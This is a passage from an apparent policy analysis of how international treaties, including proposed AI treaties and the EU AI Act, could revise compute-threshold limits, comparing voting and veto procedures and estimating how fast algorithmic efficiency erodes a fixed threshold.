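EPA and NRDC agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to decide whether an adjustment is enforceable in the United States. Judge Edwards, who wrote separately, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

The case for treating adjustments as American law is stronger than it was for the exemption decisions. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", but amendments only once they have entered into force. The Protocol also expressly makes adjustments binding. The judges accepted the 2005 deadline without question, even though the parties had created it by adjustment.

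However, the constitutional worry might apply even more strongly to adjustments, because they are meant to bind and they change American obligations without a Senate vote. If a company challenged one, a court would have to weigh Congress's advance approval of the procedure against the limits on what Congress may delegate. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Supreme Court had not settled whether American courts can enforce the decisions of a body created by treaty.

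Congress may also prefer to see an adjustment before accepting it. After the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the methyl bromide deadline in 1997, Congress changed the Clean Air Act to match, but told EPA to follow a schedule "not more stringent than" the one in effect on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later moved the deadline from 2005 to 2003, the adjustment would have bound the United States internationally, but EPA could not have relied on this provision to enforce the earlier date.

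An AI treaty could create the same gap. The parties might vote to lower a compute ceiling, and the vote might bind the United States while American regulators had authority to enforce only the old ceiling. Congress could close the gap with a law that automatically updated the domestic ceiling to match the treaty, but that law would raise the question the judges avoided.

### Legal systems that accept outside decisions

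By contrast, Article 92 of the Dutch constitution allows a treaty to give legislative powers to an international institution. Under Article 93, the institution's decisions can bind people in the Netherlands once the government has published them, if their content is suitable for that. Article 94 requires Dutch courts to set aside national laws that conflict with such decisions.

A Dutch court would have asked whether the conditions on stocks were precise enough to bind anyone, and it might still have rejected a claim like NRDC's on that ground. But it would not have started from the worry that an international body can't make law. In the 1990 Sevince case, the European Union's Court of Justice also held that people could rely in national courts on certain decisions of a council set up under an agreement with Turkey. Those decisions required both sides' consent, though, so the court was not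 enforcing a rule against a party that had voted no.

The contrast may reflect power as well as legal tradition. A medium-sized trading country can rarely dictate terms abroad, so it has more to gain from common rules that other countries can't easily escape. Either way, the American difficulty comes from American law, not from binding votes in general.

### Protections that powerful states have bargained for

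The clearest protection is an individual veto. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties and then ratification by a majority, and both majorities must include the three original parties: the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union (now Russia). Once in force, the amendment binds every party, so any party except these three can end up with an obligation it opposed.

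In January 1991 the parties held a conference on a proposal to turn the treaty into a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States and Britain made clear that they would veto the amendment, and the conference ended without a vote on it. The parties did vote 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to continue consultations, with the United States and Britain voting against.

France and China both tested weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, and neither joined the treaty. Bélanger and Morin therefore go too far in describing the original three parties as the only states able to carry out the prohibited tests, which would mean that no other state had much to lose. A veto reserved for the founders does not protect powers that emerge later, and an AI treaty might have to deal with new leading developers within a few years.

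Weighted voting can give a state a veto even if the treaty doesn't name that state. Amendments to the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund need acceptance by three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16 percent, so it can block any amendment alone. Members also exempted a few matters from majority decision, including changes to a member's quota, its financial stake in the Fund, which require that member's consent.

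The table compares five procedures that can bind every party, all of which the United States has accepted:

| Procedure | What it takes to bind everyone | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, amendments | A majority that includes the three original parties | Yes |
| UN Charter, amendments | Two-thirds of members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | Yes |
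| International Monetary Fund, most amendments | Three-fifths of members with 85% of the votes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups of parties | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, changes to the schedules | No objection, or two-thirds at the Conference | No |

The two procedures without an American veto are narrow in scope, and both cover things the United States had largely decided to give up. Its companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and it was already planning to destroy its chemical weapons. By contrast, the American government regards leadership in advanced AI as a national priority. Five treaties are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that limiting the scope of a vote may not be enough to win a powerful state's consent when it wants to keep the activity.

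Withdrawal clauses give states further protection. A party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Changes to the convention's schedules of chemicals normally take longer than that to enter into force, so a party that objects strongly enough to a change can leave before being bound by it. The Montreal Protocol's one-year notice period prevents this. An AI treaty would probably need a quick exit to attract military powers, but a short notice period also gives the remaining parties little time to respond if a state leaves to build something dangerous.

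### American and Chinese positions on AI rules

The US government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the United Nations that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In the same remarks he dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. At a summit in India in February 2026, he argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

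The United States kept this position later in 2026, while heads of American AI companies were calling for international cooperation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios explained the position more fully to the Security Council the next day, saying that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports.

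Kratsios's argument about elected representatives is the familiar sovereignty objection, and it applies most directly to votes that bind a state against its will. It would not apply to a treaty under which Congress approved each new limit, but Trump's wording seems to rule out even that, since it covers any form of international regulation. The same administration fought the shipping levy, which would have taken effect by tacit acceptance, and objected to the levy itself as well as the procedure. A better amendment clause alone is therefore unlikely to win American support.

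The United States has left a little more room for agreements on particular dangers. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he also saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Government positions also change. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that the American statement to the Security Council in 2025 differed in tone from earlier ones, and a treaty drafted now might come before a different president and Senate.

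China's government has been more favourable to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports a leading role for the United Nations, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation at the same time. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (September 2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

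This falls short of agreeing to binding votes. The 2025 plan sets no numerical limit on AI systems and includes respect for national sovereignty among its principles. China's control under a UN framework would also depend on which body made the decisions, since it has a veto in the Security Council but could lose in a body where every country has one vote. China could support UN oversight and still insist on a veto, or on the right to decline each new limit as it does under the Stockholm Convention.

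## How draft AI treaties and the EU AI Act provide for changing their limits

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would limit frontier AI, but no government has adopted one. Most drafters accept that a compute ceiling will need frequent changes. They disagree about who should approve a change, and some leave this open. The European Union already has a compute threshold in law and a procedure for changing it, but crossing the threshold triggers extra safety duties rather than a ban.

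### One official's power to change the limit at once

One of the most detailed texts is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far smarter than humans would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. The treaty's drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and call their numbers best guesses.

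Article IV of the draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers were using for near-frontier models in August 2025. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Parties must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can refuse them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

The agency would have a conference of all the parties, an Executive Council of 15 states, and a Technical Secretariat led by a Director-General. Normally, a threshold would change as follows:

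1. The agency tests models trained within the limits to find out how capable a given amount of compute now makes them.
2. The Director-General proposes a new threshold to the Executive Council.
3. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so within 24 hours, it votes, and a majority is enough.
4. The new threshold binds every party. No state has to ratify it, and the draft contains no opt-out.

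If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The same power covers the boundaries of banned research and the size of the computer clusters that the agency monitors.

Suppose that on 1 March the Director-General cuts the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP while a company is partway through a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that the agency had approved. The company's government must now halt the run, which can resume only with the agency's permission. If the Council hasn't approved the cut by the end of the month, the old ceiling returns.

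An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes about a year from proposal to entry into force, and an amendment to MARPOL takes at least 22 months. None of the treaties described earlier lets a single official tighten a limit for every party, even temporarily. The draft sets no maximum size for a change and does not specify whether the Director-General may repeat a change that has lapsed. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to recall the Director-General.

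### Six votes out of fifteen

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would have permanent seats on the Council, as they do on the UN Security Council. The parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote and no veto.

The Council needs ten members present to make a decision, and a change passes with a majority of those "present and voting". If only ten attend and all of them vote, six votes can keep a tighter limit in force. Six states are 40 percent of the Council, and would be 4 percent of the parties if the treaty had 150. If abstentions don't count as votes and four of the ten abstain, four votes would be enough.

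When all 15 members are present and voting, a decision needs eight votes, so eight of the ten elected members could impose a limit that all five permanent members opposed. But if the five permanent members and one elected member stayed away, the remaining nine would be too few to take a decision, and an emergency cut would lapse after 30 days. A large enough group could therefore block decisions by staying away, but the United States and China could not do so by themselves.

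The drafters' commentary differs slightly from their text. It describes approval by a simple majority of Council members, which would be eight votes regardless of how many attended. The difference would matter in a close vote on whether a company may finish an expensive training run.

A state could not escape a new limit by leaving the treaty. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips under the agency's supervision. After it leaves, other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it, which can include military strikes. A government that ratified this draft would therefore consent in advance to limits of any size, without a veto or an opt-out. The United States has accepted binding votes without an American veto in a few treaties, but those votes covered chemicals it was largely prepared to give up.

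The drafters acknowledge that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, and that governments may doubt the agency's independence from its strongest members. As alternatives, they suggest a treaty between only the United States and China, or separate procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each definition matters and how quickly it goes out of date.

### Conflicts with the amendment clause

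The draft's main text is much harder to amend. Under Article XIV, any party may propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it. Paragraph 4 then requires all parties to accept it, "with no negative votes". Under paragraph 5, however, a proposal that the Executive Council recommends counts as approved if no party rejects it within 90 days.

The two paragraphs can give opposite results. Suppose 149 of 150 parties accept an amendment and one never replies. The amendment seems to fail under paragraph 4, because one party has not accepted it, but it passes under paragraph 5 if the Council recommended it. The drafters may have meant paragraph 5 as an exception for recommended proposals, but they don't explain how the paragraphs relate to each other.

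In either case, a single rejection would defeat the amendment. Paragraph 5 of the AI draft resembles the silence rule for the chemical weapons schedules, but under the chemical weapons treaty a disputed change goes to a conference that can outvote the objector.

Ninety days is also very short. MARPOL gives parties at least ten months to object to shipping amendments, yet Finland often objects only to gain time. Those amendments still take effect for other states, but under paragraph 5 such an objection would defeat the amendment for everyone.

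A more serious conflict is over how the thresholds can be changed. The figure of 10^24 FLOP is in Article IV, so changing it would seem to require an amendment, which Article XIV defines as a revision to the treaty's articles. But Articles III and IV let the agency change the figure by majority vote. Article XIV addresses this by reserving the amendment procedure for "fundamental revisions" of an article's purpose and leaving definitions and methods to the agency.

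It is unclear how far a numerical limit can be changed before the change alters the treaty's purpose. Cutting the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would ban every run that Article IV currently permits under supervision. A party could argue that this required an amendment, because the preamble includes a promise to preserve access to the benefits of safe AI. But the draft refers disputes to the Executive Council, which would already have approved the cut.

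The drafters say they made amendments difficult partly to protect the treaty against "short-term pressures to relax thresholds". Article XIV does not provide this protection, because Article III also allows increases. If the Director-General proposed a higher ceiling, six votes could be enough to adopt it.

By contrast, the Council needs a two-thirds majority to authorise an exception to the ceiling, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It could therefore raise the ceiling for everyone more easily than it could exempt a single medical project. The original Montreal Protocol instead required broader support to cancel its scheduled 50 percent cut than to tighten its limits.

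The drafters also suggest that a real treaty might leave such numbers out of its main text. Moving the thresholds to an annex might also change who controls them, because under Article III the conference of all parties revises the annexes on the Council's recommendation. The draft does not state what majority the conference would need.

### A version with American and Chinese vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a revised design from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California. It keeps much of the earlier draft's wording, including the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and the Director-General's 30-day power, but its Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China.

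| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states, one vote each | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Emergency change by the Director-General | Immediate, for 30 days | Immediate, for 30 days |
| Keeping that change in force | Majority of members present and voting | Approval by the Council, with a veto for each member |
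| Specific exceptions to the ceiling | Two-thirds of the Council | Technical staff decide, subject to each member's veto |
| Amending the main text | Every party accepts, or none rejects a recommended proposal within 90 days | Consensus of the Council |

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can respond more quickly if fewer parties have to approve a change. They also think its voting rules should reflect these two countries' lead in AI.

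The emergency power is less secure in this version. Each Council member may veto decisions by the technical staff, and the text does not exempt emergency changes during the 30 days. If the veto applies from the start, China or the United States could cancel a cut on the day it was made, but if it applies only after the 30 days, both countries would have to accept the cut until then.

Either country could tighten the limit in practice even if the other vetoed a lower ceiling, because every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. Suppose the United States wants to lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and China vetoes the change. American inspectors could still refuse every Chinese run above 10^23, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. Raising the official ceiling would require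 both countries to agree.

This would be reassuring if the main danger were too loose a limit. It would also let either country hold up the other's permitted research for reasons unrelated to safety, and a government repeatedly refused in this way might leave the agreement.

Under the 2025 agreement, other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would only have to consider them. If the United States and China agreed on an amendment, it would bind every party, even if all the others opposed it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty gives its three original parties a veto over amendments, but it also requires approval by a majority of all parties.

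Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. Some might, but a middle-sized power such as France or India would have to let the United States and China rewrite its obligations. Nearly every country except those two, which hold vetoes, would then object on grounds of sovereignty. The text allows the Council to expand, which could win over a few important states, but every new member with a veto would make agreement harder.

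### Proposals that leave the voting rule open

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), acknowledges that its limits will go out of date but sets no voting rule for changing them. It proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would later take over adjusting both thresholds.

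The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, so the ban could apply long before the agency existed. During that time the parties could review the ceiling, but the text has no voting rule and no amendment article. Presumably the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply, and a lower ceiling would bind only the states that agreed to it. Until they agreed, the existing ceiling would allow more capable models as training methods improved.

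Whoever can revise the rule for counting operations can also loosen the limit without changing the stated number. Miotti and the draft published with the book both set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the book's draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. A developer using a less precise number format could argue that its operations count for less under Miotti's definition.

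*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, and governments would have to pause a project if the risk were unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. They could also supplement it with other measures.

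This would leave revisions to people who know the technology, but the proposal does not explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. If they had to be unanimous, each government could block a change through its own institute. If a majority were enough, officials from other countries could bind a state whose institute had voted no. Many countries also have no institute. Scholefield and colleagues consider China's participation essential, but note that it had no official national institute when they wrote.

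They also cite the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who recommend that governments revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. An annual conference would be too slow for that, as would every existing treaty procedure described earlier. Only an emergency power like the Director-General's, or a standing technical body with its own authority, could revise thresholds that often.

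Other writers prefer to start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a single detailed treaty could lock in its rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. They suggest that the convention should contain specific duties where states already agree, list the protocols that governments must negotiate, and perhaps set deadlines for them. The conference of the parties could also develop basic verification arrangements without waiting for a protocol.

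A protocol can enter into force long after its framework convention. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Cartagena Protocol ten years after the biodiversity convention. The gap was only four months for the ozone treaties. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a framework regime can lose coherence if states ratify different protocols.

A protocol is a good way to add a new subject, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, but it still needs a rule for revising any ceiling it sets. The Montreal Protocol is itself a protocol to a framework convention, and its limits could change quickly because it contained the adjustment procedure. Without a similar clause, an AI protocol's ceiling would be as hard to revise as one in an ordinary treaty.

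*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a convention with protocols, which governments would adopt quickly and improve "incrementally over time". Its protocol on public safety would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, higher-risk ones would need licences, and only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk ones. Nobody could build systems that posed an extreme risk until adequate safeguards existed.

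Under this design, the most important revisions might be changes to the boundaries between levels. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards. Moving a type of system from the licensed level to the laboratory-only level could count as either a political decision or a technical standard. Negotiators using these categories would need to settle which it is in advance, because that would determine how much say governments had.

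### How the European Union can change its threshold

By 2024, the EU, the United States and California had written compute thresholds into law or draft law. Scholefield and colleagues cite these as precedents for letting an official body revise the threshold. Only the EU's is in use, because California's governor vetoed the state's bill in 2024 and President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025.

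Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so is classed as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold that are similarly capable, without changing the threshold itself.

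Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technological progress makes this necessary. Scholefield and colleagues attribute this power to the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission would use a delegated act, a measure that changes less essential parts of a law under authority that the legislators have granted beforehand. Article 97 sets out the procedure:

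1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states and adopts the new threshold.
2. It notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member states vote.
3. Each institution has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold enters into force. It can do so sooner if both confirm that they won't object.

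If either the European Parliament or the Council objects, the change does not take effect anywhere in the EU. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs a qualified majority of at least 72 percent of member governments (20 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

This is a form of tacit acceptance, but it gives individual governments much less power than the shipping treaties do. Even if 19 of the 27 governments opposed a new threshold, they could not stop it through the Council, and it would bind them too. Under MARPOL's one-third rule, nine objections would block it.

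The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke it at any time.

The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold so far, so nobody knows how the institutions would handle a contested change. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, the Commission might raise the threshold to avoid covering systems that are no longer exceptional. A ceiling meant to prevent catastrophe would probably need to be lowered over time, because better methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous.

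### Why other states could not easily copy it

The EU procedure depends on institutions that most groups of states don't have. Member states have accepted that EU regulations apply directly in national law and that the Court of Justice can rule on disputes about them. A new threshold would therefore take effect in all 27 countries without national legislation. In the United States, by contrast, a vote under an AI treaty could create an international obligation that regulators had no domestic authority to enforce.

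The European Parliament also partly answers the sovereignty objection, because citizens of every member state elect it and it can reject a new threshold or take back the Commission's power. An AI treaty that included the United States and China would have no comparable parliament, so if its members copied the three-month objection period, only governments could object.

EU governments also have reasons unrelated to AI to accept a decision they dislike. A country that lost a vote on the compute threshold would still benefit from the single market and might win the next vote on farming or energy. It could escape the threshold only by leaving the EU. A separate AI treaty would offer a dissatisfied state fewer benefits for staying.

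The AI Act also constrains states less than a global ceiling would. It mainly regulates companies that offer their models in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, whose governments never had to consent. It does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. So even the EU's members, after decades of integration, have not let the Commission set compute thresholds for their armed forces.

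An AI treaty could more easily copy the EU AI Act's limits on delegation. Parties could authorize a technical body, for five years at a time, to adjust a ceiling, and keep the right to withdraw that power by vote. An outvoted government would have no veto, but the parties could end the arrangement without leaving the treaty. They would have to decide whether the last ceiling stayed in force afterwards, since a vote to withdraw the body's power could otherwise also remove the limit.

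## One AI limit tested under each procedure

In this hypothetical case, sixty countries, which together host all the world's AI computing power, have joined a treaty under which a company needs a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The company must pass common safety tests to get one. A party now proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25. Fifty-nine parties support the change, and Party A, which has most of the computing power, opposes it.

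Both numbers have precedents. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU uses 10^25 and that the revoked American order used 10^26. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26, so some models would already need a licence under the old threshold.

The cut would affect many more companies. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second. Assuming a company achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, while a run of 10^25 takes about 3,200 for the same time.

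### Who has the computing power

The research institute Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The example therefore gives Party A 72 percent, Party B 10 percent and the other 58 parties 18 percent between them. It doesn't predict how the United States or China would vote.

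Other estimates are similar. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 percent now. For 2031 it assumes 15 percent for China, 5 percent for Europe and 11 percent for other countries, which would leave the United States with 69 percent.

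China's share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. But even if Party B had twice the estimated computing power, Party A's share would fall only to about 65 percent.

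A treaty that weighted votes by computing power would also need a rule for assigning that power to countries. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and these companies can build data centres abroad. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would count towards the United Arab Emirates by location but towards the United States by ownership. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Governments would probably argue for whichever rule gave them more votes.

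### The result under each procedure

Each procedure needs a few adaptations to fit 60 parties. Computing power replaces consumption in Montreal's 1987 rule and tonnage in the weighted version of tacit acceptance. For the 1990 rule, the parties are divided into ten "developer states", whose companies train large models, and 50 others. For filed differences, an elected council of 12 needs eight votes to adopt a standard. The emergency order follows the draft treaty in which a director-general can change the threshold for 30 days and a council of 15 can then keep the change in force.

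| Procedure | Does the change pass? | Is Party A bound? | Computing power under the new threshold | What Party A can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No | No | None | Demand concessions for its consent |
| Montreal, 1987 rule | No: supporters hold only 28% of computing power | No | None | Demand concessions for its vote |
| Montreal, 1990 rule | Yes | Yes | 100% | Comply, or leave the treaty |
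| Tacit acceptance, counting parties only | Yes | Not if it objects | 28% | Recruit 19 more objectors to stop the change for everyone |
| Tacit acceptance, also weighted by computing power | No: Party A's objection stops it | No | None | Offer to withdraw its objection in return for a weaker text |
| Filed differences | Yes | Not if it files | 28% | Keep the old threshold and seek recognition for its licences |
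| Emergency order | Yes, for 30 days | Yes | 100% while the order lasts | Persuade council members to let the order lapse |

Weighting by computing power gives Party A a veto under both of the rules that use it. The other 59 parties together have 28 percent of the computing power, so they can't reach half even if they all agree. Party B, with 10 percent, would have no veto. In shipping, by contrast, the three largest registries together have less than half the world's tonnage.

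Negotiators could cap the weight of any one party. With a cap of 20 percentage points, the total would be 20 + 10 + 18 = 48, and Party A would have 42 percent of it. Party A could then block the change only with another four points, which Party B alone could supply. Any cap below 28 points would remove Party A's individual veto, because the other parties have 28 points between them. But Party A's negotiators could do the same arithmetic, so negotiating the cap would mean negotiating whether Party A keeps its veto.

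Party A can't block the cut alone under the 1990 rule, but it can with four allies among the ten developer states, because the cut would then have only five votes in that group, one short of a majority. Without those allies, Party A would need 20 other parties to vote against the cut to defeat it under the two-thirds requirement.

The results in the table assume a vote of 59 to 1, which may make the voting procedures look more effective than they would be in a real dispute. Party A, with 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, could offer other governments chips and cloud services, or threaten them as the United States threatened supporters of the shipping levy. If it persuaded 20 governments to join it, the vote would be 39 to 21 and the cut would fail under every rule that needs two-thirds of the parties.

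### What happens while the parties wait

A fixed compute threshold loosens while the parties wait for an amendment to take effect, because training methods keep improving. Under MARPOL, an amendment takes at least 16 months to go from adoption to entry into force. If training efficiency triples every year, the same amount of computation would do about 4.3 times as much (3^(16/12)) by the end of that period.

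The factor of 3 comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured how quickly the price of running open models fell and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The estimate covers only running models, and training could improve at a different rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* found this estimate close to two others, which imply that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months.

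Other researchers get very different numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of 10 from direct comparisons of models, but calls the method quite unreliable. The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI, the institute that drafted the agreement with American and Chinese vetoes, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

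| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (range 1.5× to 7.5×) | 3.4× (1.7× to 15×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.3× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2.5× to 11× |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 22× (2.5× to 184×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10× (range 2× to 400×) | 22× (2.5× to about 2,900×) |
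| MIRI | About 60× | About 235× |

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and because models soon outgrow the tests used to compare them over time. The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. This seems the most relevant measure for a licence threshold, because it determines how soon an unlicensed company can match a model that once needed a licence.

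A company can also catch up by distillation, in which it trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation used to train that model. Three percent of 10^26 is 3 × 10^24, which is below even the proposed threshold. DistilBERT was an early model and much smaller than frontier systems, so the ratio may not hold for them.

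A limit might also slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If most gains are of this kind, a rule that kept training runs from growing would slow efficiency gains below the threshold.

Estimates based on older data may now be too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

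METR is better known for its "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become 16 times as long in 16 months. Tadepalli cites doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019, which would make the tasks about 13 and 6 times as long over the same period.

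However, the time horizon also grows because companies use more computation, which a limit might prevent. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. If only that part continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(4 × 0.46), or about 3.6, instead of doubling four times. This is close to the 4.3 from the efficiency estimate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the true pace is slower still, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tests.

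The table below compares the shortest time from proposal to entry into force under each procedure. The last three columns show how much more a fixed amount of computation could do by then, at three possible rates of improvement.

| Procedure | Minimum time | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Immediate | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Filed differences, with the usual consultation | 6 months | 1.4× | 1.7× | 3.2× |
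| Montreal adjustment, either voting rule | About 12 months | 2× | 3× | 10× |
| Tacit acceptance under MARPOL | 22 months | 3.6× | 7.5× | 68× |
| Ratification at the speed of the Kigali Amendment, from adoption | 27 months | 4.8× | 12× | 178× |

Unanimity has no fixed minimum time. The Kigali Amendment is only a rough guide to how long it would take, because the amendment entered into force without every party's ratification. Waiting for all 60 governments to ratify would probably take longer.

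The proposal would cut the threshold tenfold. If efficiency triples each year, the gains cancel that cut in about 25 months, so most of the benefit would be lost before a new threshold applied under a MARPOL-style procedure. By then, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do what would have taken 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of the proposal. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the gains would cancel the whole cut in the year that a Montreal adjustment takes.

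The parties could allow for the delay by proposing a lower number. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of about 1.3 × 10^24 would have the same effect in 22 months as 10^25 has today. The limit would need to be 2.8 × 10^24 if efficiency doubles each year, or 1.5 × 10^23 if it grows tenfold. The highest of these numbers is 19 times the lowest, so Party A would have plenty of room to dispute the choice.

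Developers would also have more chips by then. World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, it would be nearly five times as large after 16 months. Companies that expected a stricter rule would have reason to start their largest unlicensed runs before it took effect. The parties could apply the rule to runs still unfinished on that date, but this wouldn't cover models already trained.

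### What an opt-out costs

A treaty could instead limit the probability of catastrophe. Suppose ten states have frontier developers and each keeps its risk of causing a worldwide catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 a year. If the risks are independent and this small, the total risk is very nearly their sum: 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

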